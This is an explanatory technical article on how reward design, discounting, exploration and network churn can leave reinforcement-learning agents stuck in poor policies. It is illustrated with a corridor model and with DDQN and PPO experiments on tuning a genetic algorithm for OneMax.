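# How the shape of a reward function can trap a reinforcement-learning agent in a poor policy

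## How an agent learns from rewards, and what it means to be trapped

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. A designer who wants a robot to walk, or a program to win a video game, writes a reward function, which is a rule that assigns numbers to events. The agent then has to work out for itself how to walk or win.

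Training of this kind often gives poor results, and the reward is a common reason. Some agents settle early on a mediocre way of acting and repeat it for the rest of a long run, while others find a good one and then lose it. Which of these happens depends partly on the learning method and partly on details of the reward that can seem minor: how often it differs from zero, how large it is, and whether the designer has added a constant or a bonus for partial progress.

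### A corridor with two rewards

*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models a foraging animal as an agent in a corridor of sites numbered 0 to d. The model is small enough to work through by hand. Site 0 holds a reward of 1, site d holds a larger reward R, and the sites between them hold nothing. The rewards never run out, so the agent collects the reward again on every step it stays at either end. It starts at site 0 and does not know that the far reward exists.

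The agent's state is the situation it is in, here just the number of its site. Its actions are the moves open to it: a step left, a step right or, at either end, staying put. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on, in which later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 0, the less weight the agent gives to later rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

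In the corridor, staying at site 0 forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Walking to the far end and staying there has a return of γᵈR/(1 − γ), ignoring the single unit of reward the agent may collect as it sets out, so the far end is the better choice when γᵈR > 1. If R = 5, d = 10 and γ = 0.99, walking has a return of about 452 and staying has a return of 100. Lowering γ to 0.8 makes staying the better policy, with a return of 5 compared with about 2.7 for walking, even though the corridor and its rewards are the same.

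### Learning values, and learning a policy directly

One family of methods learns how good each action is. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. An agent that knew the true Q-values of the best policy could simply take the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, everywhere. Q-learning starts from guesses, often all zero, and corrects one of them after every step:

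Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is the learning rate, which sets how large each correction is. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which itself relies on an estimate of the next state's value.

Murphy works through an example with three squares in a line, a reward of 1 for moving from the last square into the goal, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. When the agent first reaches the goal, only the final move acquires a value, 1. In the next episode (one run from start to finish), the move before it acquires a value of 0.9, and in the third, the first move acquires 0.81. Values spread back one square per episode, but only once the agent has reached the goal for the first time.

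An agent stumbles on better actions by exploring, which means trying actions other than the one that now looks best. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Murphy states the conditions under which Q-learning is guaranteed to work when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. The estimates converge to the true best values provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. Much of what follows is about what happens when one of those conditions fails, or holds only over a run too long to be useful.

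The other family skips the values and adjusts the policy itself. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, let θ stand for the adjustable numbers behind that probability, and let J be the expected return. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ]

The average E runs over the states and actions the agent actually meets, with earlier ones weighted more heavily because of discounting. Roughly, the method makes an action more probable to the extent that good returns follow it. Single returns are very noisy, so most modern versions add a second learner. The policy is then the actor, and the second learner, the critic, estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s under the current policy. After each step the critic supplies a measure of surprise,

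δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and the actor updates θ ← θ + ηγᵗ δ ∇ log π(a|s), where t counts the steps since the episode began. An action that turned out better than the critic expected becomes more likely, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely.

For many kinds of policy, these methods provably reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. That policy can be far from the best one, as the corridor shows. Wolfe and Plotkin computed the expected return for every fixed exploration rate ε and found one peak at ε = 0 and, except in extreme cases, a second at an intermediate rate. A little exploration reduces the reward the agent collects at the near end and rarely takes it to the far end. So an agent that started at ε = 0 and tuned it in small steps would stay at zero, even when the other peak is higher.

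Two standard agents recur in the experiments, and both replace the table with a neural network. DDQN (double deep Q-network) is Q-learning with two copies of the network. One copy picks the best next action, and an older copy estimates that action's value. This reduces the overestimates that arise when the same noisy estimates are used both to pick an action and to value it. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an actor-critic method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, in one update.

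### What can vary in a reward

Two reward functions for the same task can differ in how often they are non-zero. The corridor's reward is sparse. The agent gets nothing between the ends, so it learns nothing there about which way to go. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) compared two such reward functions on a similar chain of states. With a reward only at the goal, the time ε-greedy took to find it grew exponentially with the length of the chain. With a reward of −1 in every state except the goal, ε-greedy did about as well as a method built for directed exploration.

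Rescaling rewards or adding a constant to them can greatly change how an agent learns, even when the best policy stays the same. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, point out that replacing every reward r with kr + b, where k is positive, turns each optimal Q-value into k times itself plus b/(1 − γ). This preserves the ranking of actions, and therefore the best policy, at least in a task that never ends. In their grid world, where the only reward is +1 at the goal, subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning find the goal much sooner.

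Rewards may also be noisy. Murphy describes a choice between stopping with a reward of 0 and moving on to a state with many actions, each with a reward that averages −0.1 but varies widely at random. Stopping is better, but a Q-learner tends to move on because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

Then there are the terms that designers add on purpose. A cost per step makes dawdling expensive, but it can make exploring expensive too: on the test chain in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), every move towards the only reward carries a small charge, so the first lesson available to the agent is to stop moving that way. Bonuses for partial progress can help or harm. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) compares three rewards for one maze. With a reward at the goal alone, ε-greedy may need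 a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the path. A trail of small "breadcrumb" rewards along the right path makes the task easy. A trail that leads elsewhere draws the agent into a corner, where it gets stuck, although reaching the goal is still worth more. (One family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy as it was.)

### Three ways to end up at the near end

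Suppose the designer wants the agent at the far end of the corridor but finds it staying at site 0 after a long training run. This could have three different explanations.

The reward may favour the wrong policy. With R = 5, d = 10 and γ = 0.8, staying at site 0 is the best policy, so an agent that stays there has learned perfectly. The discount factor counts as part of the specification here, since the ranking of policies depends on it as much as on the rewards. An added bonus can also make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose γ is 0.99 again and the designer, to draw the agent towards the far end, adds a reward of 12 for each arrival at site 5. Shuttling between sites 4 and 5 now yields an average of 6 per step, compared with 5 at the far end. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The guarantee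 for Q-learning doesn't help in such cases, because the agent converges to the policy that is optimal under the designer's specification.

An agent can also be trapped when the reward function is correct, because it may never find the better reward. With γ = 0.99, the far end is worth more than four times as much as the near one, but the agent's estimates can't reflect this until it has reached the far end once. Until then, every greedy move is back toward site 0. In the middle of the corridor, the agent steps away from the near reward with probability ε/2, so with ε = 0 it never leaves. At ε = 0.2, it moves right one time in ten and left nine times in ten, and each extra site multiplies the expected search time by about nine. The first crossing takes about 46,000 steps on average when d = 5 and about 2.7 billion when d = 10, regardless of the size of R.

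*Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) recounts Whitehead's 1991 proof that, for a broad class of tasks, the experience an ε-greedy Q-learner needs grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020), Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto attribute this difficulty to a lack of persistence, because the agent usually follows a random step away with a greedy step back. In their method, the agent repeats its random action for a random number of steps, which improved exploration on a large set of tasks.

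Wolfe and Plotkin found that with R = 2.5 and d = 10, an exploration rate ε of zero gives the highest expected return, even though the far end is better for an agent that already knows about it. The agent loses more reward by searching than it gains by finding the far end, and a fixed ε keeps moving it away from the far reward after it has arrived. Staying put is therefore not a failure for an animal, which lives on the reward it collects while learning, but it is a failure for an engineer who cares only about the policy at the end of training.

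The remaining possibility is that the learner reached the right policy and then lost it. This should not happen if the learner stores its estimates in a table and nothing in the corridor is random. But in a neural network, all the sites share the same weights, so an update at one site shifts the estimates at others. If the agent has settled at the far end and trains mostly on what happens there, its estimates for the middle of the corridor may drift. If the greedy action at site 3 then flips to the left, an agent that starts its next episode at site 0 will turn back at site 3 and collect the near reward again.

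*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Radiative Heat Transfer Optimization Problems* (2024) offers a similar explanation for policies that got worse with training. An agent that exploits an imperfect estimate too early trains on experiences a good policy would seldom produce, and so unlearns the part of the estimate that was sound. The reward need not be at fault. Murphy reproduces a classic counterexample with seven states and no rewards, where the true value of every state is zero. The learner's formula can represent those values exactly, yet its weights grow without bound. This divergence comes from combining an approximate formula in place of a table, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. DDQN has all three features.

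### Stagnation and the learning curve

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, use "stagnation" to mean a state in which the agent fails to keep or improve its policy although training continues. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), the earlier paper that theirs extends, called it "divergence-stagnation" and described an agent trapped in one poor policy or in a collection of them. A trapped agent may therefore keep changing its policy, but only from one poor policy to another.

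This definition identifies a trapped agent by its symptoms, and it covers both agents that never reach a good policy and agents that reach one and then lose it. It doesn't fit an agent trained on the wrong reward well, because that agent's policy may already be the best possible under that reward.

The usual way to spot trouble is to plot a learning curve, which shows average return, or some other score, against training time. In the corridor, all three failures end in the same flat line at one unit of reward per step. The agent that lost the far end should show a hump earlier on, but only if someone evaluated the policy while it was good, and averaging over several runs can hide the hump. If the designer has added a misleading bonus and the plot includes it, the curve may even climb substantially. An agent with nothing left to learn also produces a flat line, and outside toy problems the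 designer seldom knows the best attainable return to compare it with.

Nguyen and colleagues saw such curves when they trained DDQN and PPO to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm, an optimiser that improves candidate solutions by mutating and recombining them. In one example, DDQN found effective policies early and then lost them. PPO improved for the first 40,000 of 500,000 training steps but never found a good policy. Both then stagnated, as both agents did late in training in every run and at all four problem sizes, so the two histories would be hard to tell apart from that stretch alone.

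Each kind of failure needs a different fix. More exploration only reduces the reward of the agent with γ = 0.8, because its policy is already the best one for its objective. Raising γ does not help an agent that has never visited site 10. An agent that reached site 10 but then lost the policy that took it there needs steadier updates, or at least a saved copy of that policy.

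## An agent that gets worse with training: tuning a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm on which DDQN and PPO stagnated is a good test case because researchers know its best policy almost exactly. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore measure how far their agents fell short of it, as well as see that the learning curves had flattened. Their study dates from December 2025, and its predecessor, *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, came out in February 2025 and covered only DDQN.

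### Choosing a population size

The genetic algorithm has to solve a toy problem called OneMax. A candidate solution is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones in it. The algorithm has no access to this rule and can only evaluate strings one at a time. The aim is to reach the string of all ones in as few evaluations as possible. A random starting string has a fitness of about n/2.

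The algorithm holds one current string and tries to improve it in rounds. In each round, it first makes λ copies of the current string, where λ is the population size, and flips the same number of randomly chosen bits in each copy, on average about λ. It keeps the best of these mutants, which is often worse than the current string. It then builds λ new strings, taking each bit from the mutant with probability 1/λ and from the current string otherwise. This crossover step can keep a good flip while undoing bad ones. The best string from the round replaces the current one if it is at least as good.

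A round uses up to 2λ evaluations. With λ = 1 it uses only one, because the crossover string is then a copy of the mutant and the algorithm doesn't evaluate copies.

When n = 100 and a single bit is still wrong, a round with λ = 1 has about a 0.6 per cent chance of fixing it, so the last bit takes around 171 evaluations on average. With λ = 8, a round uses about 13 evaluations but succeeds 15 per cent of the time, so the average falls to about 87. Earlier in the search, many bits are wrong and a small mutation often hits one of them, so a large λ mostly wastes evaluations.

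A good policy therefore raises λ as the fitness f approaches n. Theorists derived the rule λ = √(n/(n − f)), which starts near 1.4 and reaches 10 for the last bit at n = 100. This rule makes the expected runtime grow only in proportion to n, which no fixed setting can do (Nguyen, Doerr and Le, 2025, *Multi-parameter Control for the (1+(λ,λ))-GA on OneMax via Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) proves that no other way of choosing the parameters makes the runtime grow more slowly, so a better policy can only lower the constant in front of n.

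Chen and Doerr (2023), in *Using Automated Algorithm Configuration for Parameter Control*, computed how low the constant can go. They worked backwards from the solution. The algorithm never accepts a worse string, so the expected number of evaluations still needed at fitness f, written T(f), depends only on the λ used there and on the values of T at higher fitness:

T(f) = [ c + Σ p(g) T(g) ] / p

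Here c is the expected cost of a round, p(g) is the probability that the round raises the fitness to g, the sum runs over all g above f, and p is the total probability of improvement. Since T(n) = 0, one can find the best λ for f = n − 1, then for n − 2, and so on down. The resulting policy is near-optimal, exact up to numerical precision.

Their best simplified policy for n = 500 uses one λ for each of nine fitness bands. It keeps λ at 1 up to a fitness of 468, then raises it to 6.5 and gradually to 24.5 for the last bit. Once the researchers got training to work, DDQN agents in the multi-parameter study learned a similar pattern, keeping the mutation population at 1 until about 95 per cent of the bits were right.

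An agent can therefore easily get stuck at λ = 1, which is the right choice, or close to it, at most fitness levels. It is wrong only near the end of a run, but Nguyen and colleagues found that at n = 100, more than 64 per cent of the rounds fall in this high-fitness stretch, where λ needs to change quickly.

Irace, a standard tool for tuning algorithms, has trouble there too. Chen and Doerr also used it to set a separate λ for each fitness level, and from n = 200 upwards the tuned policies were much worse than a single fixed λ. Grouping the levels into a few bands, tuning those, and then splitting them further helped a lot, but close to the solution the tuned values still drifted away from the best ones.

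### The reward and the measurements

For the reinforcement-learning agent, one round of the genetic algorithm is one step. The state is the current fitness, and the action is a choice of λ from the powers of two up to n. The reward is

r = Δf − E,

where Δf is the fitness gained in the round and E is the number of evaluations spent.

Without discounting, this reward matches the goal. In any run that reaches the solution, the fitness gains add up to n minus the starting fitness, whatever the agent does, so the policy with the highest return is the one that uses the fewest evaluations. The Δf term matters only for runs that hit a cutoff of 0.8n² evaluations, where it separates those that came close from those that didn't. But both agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which reduces a penalty 171 steps later to only 18 per cent of its value. The agents were therefore trained on a slightly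 different objective from the one the researchers had in mind.

Nguyen and colleagues trained each agent ten times on each string length (50, 100, 200 and 300 bits), for 500,000 steps per training run. DDQN explored with ε = 0.2 and started with a memory of 10,000 random steps. PPO used the default settings of a widely used software library. Every 2,000 steps, they saved the current policy and tested it on 100 runs of the genetic algorithm, which gave them 250 policies to compare per training run.

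At the end, they ran the five policies with the best test scores another 1,000 times each and kept the best one. The "best policy" in their results can therefore come from any point in training. An agent that did well briefly at the start and badly afterwards would still get a good score, which is a serious limitation when the question is whether agents decline.

The hitting rate is more useful for that purpose. It is the share of saved policies whose runtime is within a quarter of a standard deviation of a baseline's. The baseline is the square-root rule with λ rounded to a power of two. At n = 100, this band runs from about 5.6n to 6.3n evaluations. Taken literally, the definition excludes the near-optimal policy, which needs only 5.3n, but few of the agents discussed here came close enough to that policy for the exclusion to matter.

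### Results with the original reward

The table gives the expected number of evaluations divided by n, so lower is better. Each agent's figure is for its best policy. All figures come from the December 2025 paper except the row for λ = 1 throughout, which was calculated directly.

| Policy | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |
| Square-root rule | 5.45 | 5.83 | 6.17 | 6.28 |
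| Square-root rule, rounded (baseline) | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |
| λ = 1 throughout | about 5.6 | about 6.8 | about 7.9 | about 8.6 |
| DDQN, original reward | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, reward divided by n | 5.10 | 5.84 | 6.82 | 6.17 |
| PPO, original reward | 5.53 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
| PPO, reward divided by n | 5.53 | 6.40 | 7.41 | 8.04 |

With the original reward, DDQN matched the baseline at n = 50 but needed 8 per cent more evaluations at n = 100 and 37 per cent more at n = 300. At that largest size, its best saved policy was no better than keeping λ at 1 for the whole run. PPO stayed within about 2 per cent of the λ = 1 figure at every size, and sampling noise could account for much of that difference.

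The February 2025 paper describes DDQN settling, late in training, into policies that chose λ = 1 almost everywhere, which explains the match. Nguyen and colleagues found both agents stuck in the same way. They attribute this to the size of the cost term. Since E is roughly 2λ, a large λ brings a large penalty immediately. With one bit left at n = 100, choosing λ = 8 yields a reward of about −13 on average, while λ = 1 yields about −1. The only advantage of λ = 8 is that it saves the algorithm later rounds, and the agent can learn about that saving only through its estimates of later rewards.

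### Dividing the reward by n

The range of rewards also grows with the problem size. At n = 300, the agent can choose λ = 256, which uses around 500 evaluations in one round. The researchers therefore tried a scaled reward, r = (Δf − E)/n, which keeps the penalty for the largest λ near −2.

Because this rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, any difference in the results must come from the way the agent learns. DDQN improved greatly, and its best policies now beat the baseline at every size except n = 200. PPO improved slightly at sizes above n = 50 but still fell short of the baseline at every size except possibly n = 50, where the gap was under 1 per cent.

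The hitting rates show that DDQN's good policies did not last. At n = 100, scaling raised the rate over all of training from 0.05 to 0.29, but the scaled rate was only 0.18 in the second half and 0.09 in the last quarter. This implies about 0.40 in the first half and 0.27 in the third quarter. Stopping early therefore gave a fair chance of getting a policy as good as the baseline, compared with less than one chance in ten at the end of training. The February 2025 paper confirms that the best runtimes with the scaled reward came early in training.

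At n = 50 the hitting rate was 1 throughout, but the band around the baseline is so wide there, reaching about 5.9n, that even a policy stuck at λ = 1 counts as a hit.

With either reward, the reported hitting rate was zero in every period at n = 200 and n = 300. That is hard to reconcile with the scaled reward's runtime of 6.17n at n = 300, which falls inside the band, unless the policy behind it was a rare exception. The two papers also disagree about this runtime, though they agree at the three smaller sizes. The earlier paper gives about 6.93n for the same experiment, which would make the result clearly worse than the baseline instead of slightly better. One good result at n = 300, from a policy that might have lasted for a single evaluation, is weak evidence that scaling solves the larger problems.

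At n = 100, though, the agent clearly reaches a good policy and then loses it. These measurements don't show why. The network may have forgotten something it had learned correctly. Or, as its estimates improved, it may have moved towards a policy that is better under a discount factor of 0.99 but worse by the researchers' measure of runtime.

### More exploration for DDQN

Nguyen and colleagues diagnosed too little exploration, so they tried raising ε to values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at n = 100 with both rewards. Runtimes improved slightly in places but still got worse towards the end of training. With the original reward, the hitting rate was highest at ε = 0.3 but never exceeded 0.1. A higher ε also did not make the policy change noticeably more from one evaluation to the next.

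They concluded that random choices are the wrong kind of exploration for this task. They had more success subtracting a constant from every reward, a change meant to make untried actions look better.

There is some reason to doubt that lack of experience was the problem, however. The agent can choose any λ in every round, whereas the far end of the corridor was many steps away. With seven choices at n = 100 and ε = 0.2, the agent picks λ = 8 at random in about 3 per cent of steps, or some 14,000 times in a training run. Many of those tries fall near the end of the search, where λ = 8 is useful. When one bit is left, even a single round with λ = 8, followed by a return to λ = 1, saves about 13 evaluations on average.

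So the agent had plenty of data on the better action but still ended up preferring the worse one. Raising γ to nearly 1 also fixed DDQN under the original reward, without any change to ε. That is hard to explain by a lack of exploration alone, and it suggests that the discounted objective was at least part of the problem.

### Entropy, more time and better settings for PPO

PPO has no ε, because it already draws its actions at random from the probabilities it has learned. The usual way to keep those probabilities from collapsing onto one action is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices,

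H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

and is highest when all actions are equally likely. The agent receives an extra reward of βH in each state, where β sets the size of the bonus.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five values of β from 0.05 to 1 at n = 100 with the original reward. The bonus stopped PPO from settling early on λ = 1. The smallest value looked the most promising, but training remained unstable and did not converge on a good policy within 500,000 steps. The bonus encourages the agent to keep varying λ but doesn't show it which λ to use at each fitness.

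To test whether PPO needed more time, the researchers extended training to 2 million steps, four times the original number. With larger entropy bonuses, the runtimes kept fluctuating. With the scaled reward and no bonus, PPO looked promising at first but slowly deteriorated to the same poor policy it had reached with the original reward, so the extra training made the final result worse.

The last attempt was an automatic search over seven of PPO's settings, including the learning rate, the discount factor and the entropy bonus. It took about a week and tested 43 combinations, scoring each on the quality of its best policy and on how close its learning curve stayed to the baseline. The search selected a learning rate of 0.00001, which was one-thirtieth of the default and the lowest value in the search range, along with larger batches and an entropy bonus of 0.115.

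The tuned agent was steadier, but its policies were mostly no better. Its best policy improved from 5.53n to 5.36n at n = 50 but got worse at every larger size, going from 6.40n to 6.62n at n = 100 and from 8.04n to 8.27n at n = 300. The search partly rewarded a steady learning curve, so it may have favoured an agent that settled quickly on a mediocre policy. It also chose the lowest learning rate available, so a wider search might have found something else. Still, the default settings alone can't explain PPO's failure.

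The same research group met the problem again in a harder version of the task, described in *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). PPO controlled four settings: separate population sizes for mutation and crossover, the strength of mutation, and the share of bits that crossover takes from the mutant. It fixed both population sizes at 1 and the mutation strength at its lowest allowed value, regardless of fitness. The fourth setting varied randomly among values that all had the same effect. None of the attempted fixes, which were entropy bonuses, normalised rewards, a discount factor of 1 and another hyperparameter search, changed this.

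Yet at n = 100 these collapsed policies needed only about 4.9n evaluations, compared with 5.8n for the square-root rule. They did well because, at their low mutation strength, about 88 per cent of mutations flip a single bit, compared with 58 per cent at the standard strength. Single flips suit an algorithm that produces one mutant at a time. The advantage shrank as the problem grew, and by n = 500 PPO was slightly behind the rule. At n = 2,000 it needed 8.3n evaluations, compared with 6.7n for the rule. Tests that measured only runtimes, and only at the smaller sizes, would have made the collapsed agent look successful.

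## How to tell a trapped agent from a finished one

A learning curve can go flat because the agent has finished learning or because it is stuck. The curve records only how well each policy performs, and on small OneMax problems even a collapsed PPO agent had respectable runtimes. Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many of the agent's choices changed from one evaluation to the next. This count takes little compute but is easy to misread on its own.

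### Counting the states that change

If πₜ is the policy saved at evaluation t and πₜ₋₁ is the one saved 2,000 training steps earlier, their measure is

D(πₜ, πₜ₋₁) = Σ 1[πₜ(s) ≠ πₜ₋₁(s)]

The sum runs over all states s. Each term is 1 if the two policies choose different actions in that state and 0 if they agree, so D is the number of states in which consecutive policies differ.

The table gives the population size λ that an imaginary agent chooses at each of the last five fitness levels of a 100-bit problem.

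| Evaluation | f = 95 | f = 96 | f = 97 | f = 98 | f = 99 | D from previous evaluation | D from evaluation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

At evaluation 1, the agent follows the rounded square-root rule exactly. By evaluation 3 it chooses λ = 1 everywhere, and its policy doesn't change after that. The values of D are 2, 4 and 0. An agent that moved from λ = 1 to the good rule could produce the same three values.

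### Four curves at n = 100

Nguyen and colleagues expected a healthy training run to show many changes at first, while the agent tries different policies, and fewer as it settles. They plotted D for example runs at n = 100, and each combination of agent and reward gave a different curve.

| Agent and reward | D during training | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN, original | Near zero from the start | Good early on, then worse, then flat |
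| DDQN, divided by n | High at first, then falling | Better early on than with the original reward, then worse |
| PPO, original | Falls fast | Improves for 40,000 steps, then flat and poor |
| PPO, divided by n | High throughout | Unsettled at 500,000 steps; stuck on a poor policy by 2 million |

None of these combinations reliably led to a good final policy. DDQN with the scaled reward had the expected D curve, and its policy changed less and less, as in a run that converges. But the share of good policies was also falling, so the agent was settling on the wrong policy. When the researchers instead subtracted 3 from every reward, D again started high and declined, but this time the runtime approached the baseline. The D curve therefore had the same shape when the agent succeeded as when it was trapped.

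With the original reward, DDQN's policy hardly changed, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign of too little exploration. But D tracks only the greedy action. The agent kept trying other values of λ at random, but its estimates rarely changed enough to rank a different one highest. A low D from the start means experience is not changing the policy. The agent may lack useful experience, or it may be failing to learn from the experience it has. Distinguishing these requires another test, such as training a stuck agent on ideal data.

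This is also puzzling because, in the example learning curve, the agent finds good policies early and then loses them, which requires changing some of its choices. A likely explanation is that D gives every state the same weight. If the agent switches from λ = 8 to λ = 1 only where a single bit is still wrong, D is 1 out of about a hundred states, but the expected runtime rises by about 84 evaluations. That is more than half the difference between the near-optimal policy and using λ = 1 in every state.

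Other states hardly matter because the agent almost never reaches them. At n = 100, a random starting string has a fitness below 35 in only about one run in a thousand, and fitness never decreases afterwards. The agent's choices in these states, which make up about a third of those counted, can therefore change with almost no effect on the runtime. Some of the constant change in PPO's policy under the scaled reward may occur in these states.

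PPO's entropy bonus shows more directly that a policy can change without improving. With larger bonuses, PPO's policy changed more between evaluations but never became both stable and good. The agent was rewarded for varying its choices, so a high D was to be expected whether or not it was learning.

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* adds a measure of how sure the agent is of its choices. It converts the Q-values in a state into probabilities,

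p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)),

and calculates their entropy, which is low when one action's Q-value stands far above the rest. Subtracting a constant from the rewards made this entropy much higher. That is informative, because adding the same number to every Q-value leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gaps between the Q-values must have shrunk.

However, the measure does not work for comparing rewards of different sizes. Q-values of −10 and −12 give an entropy of 0.37. If all rewards are 100 times smaller, the Q-values become −0.10 and −0.12 and the entropy rises to 0.69, the maximum for two actions. The agent now looks completely undecided, although its preference has not changed.

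### Policy churn in larger networks

For many deep-learning agents, a D near zero would be surprising. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how fast the greedy policy changes in agents learning to play Atari games. In a typical run of DQN, the forerunner of DDQN, the greedy action changed in about 10 per cent of states after a single update. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. DQN makes about ten million updates in training, so at this rate the greedy action in an average state changes a million times.

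An agent's policy can keep changing after its score levels off. In Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states at that point, even though the agent's play was arguably optimal. Schaul and colleagues call this policy churn because much of the change does not improve the policy.

Their measure also works for agents such as PPO, which store a probability for each action. In each state, it is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others:

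W(s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

If both policies are greedy and choose different actions, the old action's probability drops from 1 to 0 and the new one's rises from 0 to 1, so W(s) = ½(1 + 1) = 1. If they choose the same action, W(s) = 0. The overall change is a weighted average over states, Σ d(s)W(s), where the weights d(s) add up to 1. When all states have equal weight, d(s) = 1/|S|, with |S| the number of states, and the average becomes

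Σ W(s)/|S| = D/|S|

Between evaluations 1 and 2 in the five-state example, it is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

States can be weighted by how often the search visits them instead of equally. If the genetic algorithm spends half its rounds at fitness 99 and a tenth at fitness 96, this raises the same change to 60 per cent. Weighting by visits would suit OneMax better, since most rounds take place near the end of the search, and it would ignore states that never occur.

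An Atari game has too many states to check them all, so Schaul and colleagues estimated the share of states where the policy changed by sampling from the agent's stored experience. If the true share is 5 per cent, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 states will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of it. But the stored experience changes as the agent does, so a trend in the estimate may partly reflect a change in which states are sampled. A fixed set of test states avoids this problem but leaves out situations that the agent meets only later.

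The spacing of evaluations also affects D. Suppose each state has two actions and the greedy one flips with probability 0.1 at every update. Over ten updates, each state averages one flip, but the first and last policies differ in only about 45 per cent of states, because some have flipped back. With longer gaps, the share levels off at 50 per cent. A figure per update is therefore not comparable with a figure per 2,000 training steps, and two plots of D are hard to compare unless their evaluations have the same spacing. Still, an agent with churn at Atari rates would probably show a large D at nearly every OneMax evaluation, so DDQN's policy under the original reward really was stable.

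### Where churn comes from, and whether it helps

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn more narrowly, as change in a network's output for inputs that were not in the latest training batch. D also includes the changes that the update was meant to make. For a small update on state s and action a, they approximate the change in the Q-value of some other state s̄ and action ā as

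ΔQ(s̄,ā) ≈ η [∇Q(s̄,ā) · ∇Q(s,a)] δ

Here η is the learning rate and δ is the error the update corrects. The bracketed term measures how much the two Q-values depend on the same weights. It is zero when the Q-values are stored in a table, but usually not when a neural network computes them. When the two best actions have nearly equal Q-values, a small shift is enough to change which one is greedy.

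Schaul and colleagues tested several other explanations. Churn stayed high when they trained the network on a fixed dataset, and when they trained it on actual returns instead of targets built from its own estimates. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear formula. They conclude that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a non-linear network in which every update can affect every state. They also found less churn with an algorithm that widens the gap in estimated value between the best action and the rest.

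That last result suggests that churn may explain part of the early rise in D in the OneMax curves, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to broader exploration. Their experiments do not separate the two effects. Dividing all rewards by 100 makes the gaps between Q-values 100 times smaller. Adam, the method that adjusts DDQN's weights in these experiments, takes steps whose size depends little on the size of the error, so the same steps could flip far more greedy actions with the scaled reward.

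But churn can help an agent explore. In many games, DDQN still learned well when Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after a short opening phase. A policy that changes every few moments produces varied experience even if the agent always acts greedily. The researchers then also had the agent act on a copy of the network that they refreshed only occasionally. This removed most of the churn from its behaviour, and performance collapsed in most games.

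Tang and Berseth reduced churn and came to a less favourable view of it. They added a penalty for changes in the network's output on a separate batch of data, which improved DDQN's scores on small Atari-like games and PPO's performance on most of the simulated robots they tried. The gains were clearest with larger networks. At four times the usual network width, the penalty raised PPO's final return from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid, averaged over six runs. PPO normally limits how far an update moves the policy, but only for states in the current batch, so churn can move the policy past that limit in other states.

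These results are compatible. Schaul and colleagues got most of the exploration benefit from an acting network that they refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates, so the agent needs far less change to explore than it normally produces. Tang and Berseth reduced churn without eliminating it. But for diagnosis, a high rate of change may be useful exploration, damage to a good policy, or neither.

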